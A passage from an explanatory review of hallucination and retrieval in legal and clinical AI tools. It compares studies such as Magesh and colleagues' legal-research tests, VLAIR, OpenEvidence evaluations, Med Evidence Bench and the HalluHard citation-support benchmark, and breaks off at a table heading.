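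The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it made any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as hallucinated if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The researchers graded every answer by hand, and a separate grader agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

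Unlike the AA hallucination rate, the third column of the table is a share of all questions. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
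| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI also answered accurately more often. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate mainly by leaving most questions without a complete answer. When it did answer completely, it was about as likely to be wrong as GPT-4.

These rates are out of date. GPT-4 is several generations old, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. Papers from 2026, such as *Commit or Abstain?*, still quote the range of 17% to 33%, but it describes products that lawyers used in early 2024.

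Comparing Westlaw's tool with GPT-4 still gives a rough idea of what retrieval changed, because the tool appears to have run on GPT-4. The next table shows the number of answers of each kind for six groups of questions.

| Questions | GPT-4: hallucinated | Westlaw: hallucinated | Westlaw: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-established legal rules (20) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Issues the Supreme Court decided in 2000–2019 (30) | 7 | 14 | 1 |
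| How one Supreme Court case treated another (20) | 16 | 5 | 13 |
| Disagreements between appeals courts (19) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Recent changes in the law (11) | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Who wrote an opinion (10) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

On ten questions about who wrote a judicial opinion, GPT-4 and Westlaw's retrieval tool each got only one right. But retrieval replaced false answers with incomplete ones, and a lawyer can see that an answer is missing and look it up. On questions about disagreements between appeals courts, retrieval also increased the number of accurate answers from 6 to 11.

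On well-established rules, however, GPT-4 did much better from memory. GPT-4o likewise did worse on common cloud functions when given documentation. Part of the reason may be that Westlaw's tool wrote long answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and one false sentence was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. The groups are too small for precise estimates, but the results fit the earlier finding that retrieval helps most with facts a model has rarely encountered.

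### Wrong documents, misread holdings and outdated law

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and look for likely causes, and they found more than one for some answers.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant documents | 47% | 20% | 34% |
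| The source did not apply or was no longer valid | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A legal search can fail because finding the right document requires legal reasoning. One question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but the question's wording led Ask Practical Law AI to material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

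Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them. It wrote that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had counted a lender's receipt of collateral as the return of part of the loan, when the court had held the opposite. In another answer, it presented a statement by the defendant, the company behind the game *Second Life*, as the court's view. A judge's opinion usually describes both sides' arguments and lower courts' decisions before reaching its own conclusion, so a passage can closely match the question without stating the law.

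Outdated law caused some of the errors that were hardest to notice. Lexis+ AI described *In re Arturo D.*, a California decision on car searches, as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, even though *Lopez* had overturned that decision. Because the citation was real and the link worked, a reader would have had to open *Lopez* to discover the mistake. Lexis+ AI also supplied a real case when someone asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten.

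*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited source exists and supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings. This requirement is stricter than grounding in the ordinary sense.

The causes of the errors give some support to both sides of the dispute. Better search would have prevented many of the errors in Lexis+ AI. Most of Westlaw's errors involved reasoning, and a model with better reading comprehension would probably have made fewer of them with the same documents.

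### ChatGPT with web search

By 2025 the general chatbot could search too. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT with three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers. Vals AI collected the products' responses in July 2025 and later dropped one question because of a mistake in its wording. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any research tools they liked except generative AI.

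At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They gave up to three points for accuracy and up to three for authoritativeness, which measured whether the answer cited relevant and valid sources. To earn full marks for authoritativeness, an answer had to cite the sources in the reference answer.

The legal tools averaged 80% on accuracy, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to the legal technology site LawSites. These figures are shares of the available points, not shares of answers without errors. A product could reach 80% with small errors in three of every five answers, because an answer with a small error still earns two points out of three. The lawyers probably also lost points because their answers tended to be shorter and could omit details in the reference answer.

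The legal tools averaged 76% on authoritativeness and ChatGPT averaged 70%. ChatGPT scored higher in only one category, questions that needed the most recent guidance. Vals AI attributes this to ChatGPT searching the open web by default, while legal tools often search only their own databases.

Because of this default, Vals AI compared legal databases with open web search, whereas Magesh and colleagues had compared them with a model's memory. ChatGPT's equal accuracy is therefore not evidence that a large model can do without retrieval. It is not evidence about model size either, because the products may have used different models and instructions.

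Two of the questions show how the kinds of search differ. One was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer named three, but Colorado's law expired on 1 July 2025, just as the test began. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in force, though it cited only an article, not the statutes. The legal tools found either no states or an incomplete list. The other question was what the campaign contribution limits were for 2025–2026, which the government had published in the Federal Register. All the legal tools answered correctly, while ChatGPT referred the user to the election commission's website.

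Neither kind of search helped with a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some treated it as a real estate question and some missed the right section of the law.

ChatGPT also handled questions that covered more than one jurisdiction better. Scores on these questions were 14 points lower on average than on the others, but ChatGPT's score was no lower. There were only 14 such questions, so this may not hold more widely. Every prompt named the jurisdiction to search, which removed part of the difficulty that had led to errors by the tools in 2024.

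The largest gap in the test is that the market leaders, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part. vLex entered its tool Vincent but withdrew it before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI allows any vendor to do this, so a company can keep a poor result private. The published scores may therefore make legal tools look better than they are, and they cannot show whether Lexis+ AI and Westlaw have improved since 2024. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

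### A randomised trial with law students

Lawyers seldom submit a tool's answer unchanged, so the tool's effect on their work may differ from its test score. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect in the first randomised trial in legal work of a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview) and a retrieval tool (the 2024 version of Vincent).

In the trial described by Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks that the researchers developed with practising lawyers. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The researchers assigned the tools to tasks at random, so differences in ability between students are unlikely to explain the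 results.

Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. At equal quality, gains of that size would cut a three-hour task to between about 80 minutes and two hours. The tools were particularly helpful for complex work, such as writing persuasive letters and analyzing complaints.

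o1-preview made the students' analysis deeper, while Vincent improved their work without adding hallucinations. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model with a legal database could do better than either tool. That is plausible, but the trial did not test the combination. It also cannot show how much of Vincent's advantage came from its database, because the two products differed in more than retrieval.

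### Evidence from 2026

Newer research has not filled this gap. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the evaluations of legal AI and finds that they are slow to appear and that they test different tasks, each using particular tools at one point in time. In one evaluation, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers by other professors and generally preferred the AI's. The review rightly objects that preference is poor evidence of reliability, since a reader can prefer an answer without checking its sources.

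*Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Results on invented software packages were similar, with newer models no better than the best older one.

Checking citations may also be hard to automate. A program can look up whether a case exists, but a person or a model has to read the opinion to judge whether it supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that language models' skill at verifying general facts does not carry over to this task. A second model that reviews the first one's brief may therefore miss the kind of error that Lexis+ AI made with *Lopez*. HalluHard, a benchmark that includes legal questions, checks citations against the full text of their sources.

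### Invented cases in court

Invented cases became a public issue in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

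However, the number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The trend is encouraging because lawyers' use of AI has been growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

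The latest figures will probably rise. Charlotin's current total is 232 higher than the sum of the 712 cases from last December and the 1,390 he counted in 2026, probably because he found many older cases late. The same may happen with recent ones. The count also includes only errors that a court noticed. An opposing lawyer can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but a misread holding is much harder to spot. Invented cases could become rarer while errors of the kind Magesh and colleagues described remain common.

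Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributes the incidents largely to consumer chatbots. This does not show that legal tools are safer, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with each kind of product, and people without a lawyer may be less able to check an answer. Answers from paid tools still need checking. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

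### What a curated database still adds

A legal database had an obvious advantage over GPT-4 in 2024, because GPT-4 had no documents. A general model with web search can now find many of the same statutes and opinions, since most of the law is public. But it may not find out whether a decision is still valid, because a court's web page can show an old opinion with no sign that a later court rejected it. Westlaw and LexisNexis track how later cases treat each decision and flag decisions that courts have overturned. The six-point lead in authoritativeness fits this advantage, though it comes from smaller vendors and from a scoring system that rewarded particular citations.

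The flags help only if the system uses them well. Before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, and it applied a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a later case that described the old standard but was still valid and had a positive flag. The flag covered the decision as a whole, not the outdated passage in it. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software blocked citations to flagged decisions after the model had written the sentence. If so, the safeguard made the error harder to notice, because the citation would have been the reader's best way to catch it.

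A closed collection can also miss very recent guidance that the open web may already have. A lawyer about to file a brief needs valid authority and has good reason to pay for the database, while someone who wants to know what an agency has just announced may do better with a general chatbot. Lawyers can also use the two together, since Midpage is available inside ChatGPT. Testing one current model on web search alone, and then with such a database as well, would show what the database adds. Doctors face a similar choice between a specialised clinical tool and general models.

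## Clinical questions: a specialised tool against general models

OpenEvidence uses the medical literature to answer doctors' questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 40% of US physicians use it. In June 2026, two research groups published comparisons of the tool with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence during one week. One doctor asked what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass, and another asked whether the drug semaglutide is associated with a particular eye disease. The researchers reworded the questions slightly to remove identifying details, then put them to OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working within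 their own specialties, 149 practising US physicians made 1,156 comparisons between pairs of answers to 620 questions, without knowing which system had written which answer. For each pair, they judged which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, and could also call the two about equal.

The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

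On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest ties. OpenEvidence's win difference over GPT-5.5 is therefore 30.3 percentage points. A system's overall figure is the average of its win differences against the other three systems. The table gives the overall figures for accuracy, first for the main result and then for subsets of the data.

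| Comparisons | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Counting only "much better" as a win | +9.6 | −12.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| When the system's answer was longer | +35.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| When the system's answer was shorter | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| Graders with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | −21.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
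| Graders without an account | +22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| Questions from HealthBench | +14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria. Its largest lead was in source quality, at +38.8. Similarly, the legal tools led ChatGPT in sources but not in accuracy.

A physician can prefer one of two correct answers, so OpenEvidence's win difference of 24.7 does not mean that it was correct 24.7 points more often. Its lead shrank to 9.6 when only strong preferences counted.

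### How far the result can be trusted

Answer length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor result. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and it roughly broke even when its answer was longer. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers even when they were shorter, so length does not explain its lead. OpenEvidence seems to have benefited somewhat from graders' familiarity with it, but it also led clearly among graders who had no account.

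The ratings are fairly rough. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and make all five judgments, which is enough time to notice that an answer omits something important but often too little to check a dose. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 23–38% on four criteria and only 9% on verifiability. However, random disagreement would tend to push win differences towards zero, so it can't have produced a consistent lead.

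The figure for source quality is harder to interpret. In the main condition the graders saw no citations, so they had to judge the sources from any guidelines or studies the text mentioned. When a separate group saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead in source quality rose to 59.3, but the citation style may have revealed which system wrote the answer.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for a study of its own product, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They specified the analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions protect the analysis but can't correct a skewed choice of questions or graders. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the survey. Doctors may also send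 OpenEvidence mainly the kinds of questions it answers well.

All three general models could search the web, so the study cannot show whether retrieval beats memory or how much model size matters. Feng and colleagues attribute the specialised tool's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, and acknowledge that prompts written for each general model might have improved its answers.

### The study that found the opposite

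*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians, with three general models. The tests used 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, which scores written answers against lists of points that a good answer should include. GPT-4.1 did the scoring.

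| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The gap between the general models and the clinical tools is small on the exam questions, where the difference between Claude and OpenEvidence could be due to chance. The gap is wide on HealthBench, where the clinical tools did worse mainly on completeness, communication and awareness of context. But both question sets are public, so the models may have trained on them. OpenAI also made HealthBench, as well as both the model that graded the answers and the model that came first.

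The version published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 used newer models and a panel of three AI judges. In response to reviewers, the researchers had added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing its source, and they again rated the general models higher. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. According to Spichak, it alleged that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed the relevant interests. The preprint lists his consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

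Neither the exam questions nor the AI judges are enough to explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also tested the systems on 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, though by less. They also had GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the AI judges ranked the lower places differently, but they generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best. Replacing specialists with AI judges therefore doesn't automatically put the general models ahead.

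The scoring method may matter more. An answer can earn points on HealthBench for asking the user about missing details or explaining when to seek emergency care. A specialist comparing two answers to a drug question may not care whether they do either of these things. The versions of OpenEvidence tested were also nine months apart. Vishwanath and colleagues queried it in September 2025, and Feng and colleagues in June 2026.

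The results probably also differ because the real questions came from different sources. According to Feng and colleagues, the 100 questions in the *Nature Medicine* version came from a hospital's own ChatGPT system. In each study, the preferred answers came from the same kind of product as the real questions. Doctors may well use the two kinds of product for different purposes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated centre and took no part in the study, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If many doctors do the same, the two results are compatible. A fair test would draw questions from both kinds of product and have the same specialists judge all the answers.

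### Knowing a guideline and applying it

Both studies used questions that someone had already formulated. With a real patient, the doctor may have only a page of laboratory results and must first notice what the question is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested this separately from knowledge of guidelines. Their Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels:

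- 319 multiple-choice questions ask what a named guideline recommends.
- 852 short scenarios state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it.
- 365 scenarios give a complete laboratory report from a real patient, including irrelevant results, and do not state the clinical problem.

For the scenarios, physicians divided the expected answer into points and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or another approved source. A system's score is the share of available points it earns, and an answer with a serious safety error earns none. Ten systems scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on guideline knowledge, 0.292 and 0.658 on the short scenarios, and 0.182 and 0.447 on the laboratory reports.

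One of the laboratory scenarios concerns the risk of liver scarring in someone with fatty liver disease. Doctors often estimate this risk with an index called FIB-4:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes. Suppose a 70-year-old patient has an AST of 36, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 230. The patient's FIB-4 index is (70 × 36) / (230 × √36), or about 1.8. Guidelines commonly treat a value below 1.3 as low risk, but they raise the limit to 2.0 for people over 65, so this patient is in the low-risk group. Using the 1.3 limit would suggest that the patient needs further tests.

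A model could state both limits and still get this case wrong. The four numbers may not be alarming individually, and the report doesn't mention FIB-4, so the model has to calculate it without being prompted and then apply the limit for the patient's age. Retrieval doesn't help if the model never searches for the guideline or stops reading after the first limit.

On average, the systems earned 0.77 of the points for identifying the relevant findings, 0.39 for calculations, 0.37 for applying the evidence to the patient and only 0.16 for recommending what to do next. They also earned just 0.17 for matching the case to the right evidence, but that figure exaggerates the failure. To earn those points, an answer had to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the report. A model could reach the right conclusion from an equivalent international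 guideline and get no credit for this step.

Scores also drop sharply between levels partly because multiple-choice questions are easier to score well on than open ones, and because longer answers earned more points. No physicians took the test, so we don't know how 0.447 compares with a physician's score.

OpenEvidence had the highest score on the laboratory reports, 0.447, and earned 70% of the points for applying evidence. But it came seventh on the short scenarios, with 0.363, while another medical system, Baichuan-M4, came first with 0.658. Zhao and colleagues did not test the general models with retrieval, so OpenEvidence's lead on the laboratory reports may come from its search, its training or its instructions.

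### What happens to the retrieved passages

A controlled experiment can show whether retrieval itself helps. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 200 medical questions, with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of licensing exams. The retriever fetched 16 passages per question from research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and other sources. Eighteen medical experts checked each stage. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least part of a point that a correct answer must contain.

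Only 22% of the passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16. For 31% of the questions, none were. Retrieval worked less well for exam questions than for patients' questions, probably because exam questions include long case histories with many details that can bring up irrelevant passages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages cited per answer | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant passages cited per answer | 2.6 | 1.6 |
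| Answers with no factual error, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Correct statements among those citing a relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Correct statements among those citing an irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |

Both models missed about half or more of the relevant passages and cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of which passages a model used, because it can take a fact from a passage without citing it. Still, retrieval didn't make the answers more accurate. On the full set of exam questions, it lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.6 percentage points and Llama's by 3.6.

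Some errors came from passages that were correct but did not apply to the patient. GPT-4o rightly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal with retrieval because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not apply in that context. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at once, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that dose. Other searches returned irrelevant text. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy after the search returned text about her.

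GPT-4o handled irrelevant passages much better than Llama, which supports the view that retrieval needs a capable model. Llama also cited more sources from outside the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of these, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. However, the two models differ in training as well as size.

Kim and colleagues then improved the search in two ways. The model first wrote a draft answer, which made a better search query, and a second model trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages. On MedQA, this raised Llama's score from 67.2% without retrieval to as much as 76.2%, a substantial gain without a larger model, but GPT-4o scored 92.2% with no retrieval. The improved search did not help GPT-4o there, although it added 6.6 points on a harder exam where it had more room to improve. All these gains are somewhat overstated because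 they come from the best of six settings for the number of passages.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, found similarly small effects of retrieval in five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On three sets of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and at most 80.9% with it. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 86.4% without retrieval and at most 86.9% with it. Model size therefore mattered more than retrieval on these questions. The results for written answers don't support the paper's broader conclusion that the choice of model matters far more than retrieval. On those answers, the five models' average scores without retrieval differed by only 1.3 points, about as much as the best datastore added to Llama 3.1 8B's score. These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they are a poor guide to whether an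 answer is medically correct.

### Rare cases

Retrieval helps most with rare facts, but exams mostly test common knowledge. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published case reports in which doctors had gone beyond the standard guidelines. Each question describes a patient whose usual options have run out and asks for the next step. The researchers changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses so that the questions did not simply repeat the reports. Physicians checked every question.

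GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly from memory and up to about 82% when given case reports found by search. This gain is much larger than in the exam studies, but the test favours retrieval because the datastore always contained the source report. The test also treats what the doctors did in one published case as the right answer, though it may not be the best treatment. GPT-5.2 helped write the questions and graded the answers, but physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of its grades.

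The choice of model still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 with five retrieved reports did better than specialised medical models such as Google's MedGemma did with the exact source report. Their medical training had not made up for weaker use of the evidence. Even with the source report, GPT-5.2 made errors, most often by adding treatments or later steps to the one the report supported. A physician might accept some of those answers, but others would mean giving a patient a treatment that nobody had shown to be necessary.

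Retrieval can also be worth having when it doesn't raise the score. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a local device. In its tests on HealthBench, retrieved text lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The developers argue for keeping retrieval because a nurse can compare each claim with the guideline passage cited for it. This is an advantage over an answer from memory if the passage supports the claim. HalluHard tests for that support on medical guideline questions, among others.

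## Whether cited sources support the answer: HalluHard

Search has almost solved short factual questions whose answers don't change. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with extra reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are probably faulty. But a doctor or lawyer usually needs an explanation that makes several claims, and each citation has to support the claim beside it.

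### Short answers in Google's FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions about images, closed-book questions, questions with a search tool, and requests about a supplied document. The table shows five of the models and leaves out the image questions.

| Model | Closed-book | With search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
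| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by up to 46 points without search and by up to 11 with it. Across all 15 models, the range shrinks from 61 points to 24 with search.

The two parts use different questions, so the narrower range doesn't cleanly measure the effect of search, and subtracting the first column from the second doesn't show what search added for a given model. The closed-book questions each ask for one fact that Wikipedia contains, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers kept only those that five open-weight models had all failed. Most of the search questions require combining several facts. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a special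 status to a drug, and identifies the drug only by a database number. From the search questions, the researchers dropped every one that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That filter removes many questions on which a model's stored knowledge would have helped, which alone would bring the models' results closer together.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini within each part avoids this problem. GPT-5 leads by 40 points closed-book and by 10 with search. Much of the closed-book gap comes from abstention, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13%. With search, GPT-5 mini abstained on 22.5% of the questions and answered 9.6% wrongly, while GPT-5 abstained on 9.1% and answered 13.2% wrongly. If scoring gave one point for each correct answer and subtracted more than about 2.7 points for each wrong one, GPT-5 mini would score higher with search.

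Closed-book scores also predicted search scores poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of the 15 models closed-book and thirteenth with search, and the rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.2. The filters may explain some of this, since the researchers built parts of the search set from questions that earlier Gemini models had failed.

Missing information is a less likely explanation for the scores in the last column, because the model has the document in its input. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which did better on recall and search. Making only claims that the source supports seems to be a skill partly separate from those two, and HalluHard tests it when the model also has to find the source.

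### How HalluHard works

Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne and two institutes in Tübingen published HalluHard in February 2026. It has 950 starting questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on coding. The research questions come from abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. The medical questions come from guidelines public before 2023, and most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. A typical coding question asks for five Scala libraries that keep a cluster of computers in sync. Because the papers and guidelines are older than the models, the benchmark hardly tests whether answers are up to date, which is where search has its clearest advantage.

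After the model answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. In the three fields other than coding, the model is prompted to cite a source for each factual claim, even when it cannot search. A closed-book model therefore has to recall both that a paper exists and what it contains.

To judge an answer, a language model first extracts claims that cite a source and attribute some content to it. It skips sentences without a citation, so errors in them do not count. Software then searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds of five results each, and downloads the full text of selected web pages and PDFs. An embedding model picks the most relevant parts of that text, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5 mini, with extra reasoning, reads these parts and checks whether the source exists as cited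 and fully supports the claim. If the result is inconclusive, a model with its own search tool takes over.

The judge is therefore also a kind of RAG system. It downloads whole documents but normally reads only selected passages, so it may reject a sound claim because the supporting sentence in a long guideline was not selected.

The main measure, which Fan and colleagues call the hallucination rate, is

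unsupported-claim rate = claims that fail either check / claims checked

HalluHard's hallucination rate is not comparable with the AA hallucination rate. For coding, the judge reads the whole response and fails it if it contains even one invented package, installation command, function or argument. The overall figure is the plain average of the four fields, so it mixes a share of claims with a share of responses.

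To limit the cost, the researchers ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three citation-based fields and checked five randomly chosen claims per response, or up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. For coding, they used all 200 questions, which produced 600 responses.

### A real paper cited for something it does not say

In an example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then asks for a straightforward benchmark to test it. The model recommends SimpleQA, citing the paper by Wei and colleagues that introduced it, and describes the benchmark as a set of challenging factual questions that cover diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge".

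The paper exists and the model gives its details correctly, so the claim passes the first check. The paper's questions are challenging and varied, as the claim says, but their answers must not change over time, which rules out time-sensitive knowledge. Since the source contradicts one part of the claim, the whole claim fails the second check.

A hospital that wanted to know whether a model keeps up with new guidelines might follow this mistaken advice and choose SimpleQA, whose scores don't measure that. The hospital would not catch the error by clicking the link, which leads to a real paper on the right subject.

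A true claim also fails if the cited source does not contain it. Nearly a third of the checked claims lacked support in their cited sources, and some of those claims were probably correct. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* therefore misstates the result when it reports that even the best models produce "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases".

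### Agreement between the judge and people

Two postgraduate students independently extracted and judged more than 120 claims in ten responses to research questions. This took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The table compares three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
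| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older method, and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. In half the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong, the extracts left out the evidence. HalluHard's judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. In law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on the source and 86% on the support. HalluHard reports no such check for medicine or coding.

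The judge made errors in both directions. It rejected a real physics education paper because the citation ended at page 644 instead of 645. It also accepted a claim that a trademark decision had set out a general rule about puns and double meanings. The court had only discussed the spelling of one product name, "Fish-Fri", and the human reviewer rejected the claim. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but the judge's errors can hardly explain the high failure rates. Even if the judge had wrongly rejected a sound claim in every disagreement about support, that would account for roughly 12 to 14 claims in every 100, and the best model failed on 30.

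### Gains from size and gains from search

The next table shows the average unsupported-claim rate before and after four kinds of change, then the difference in each field in percentage points. A minus sign means an improvement.

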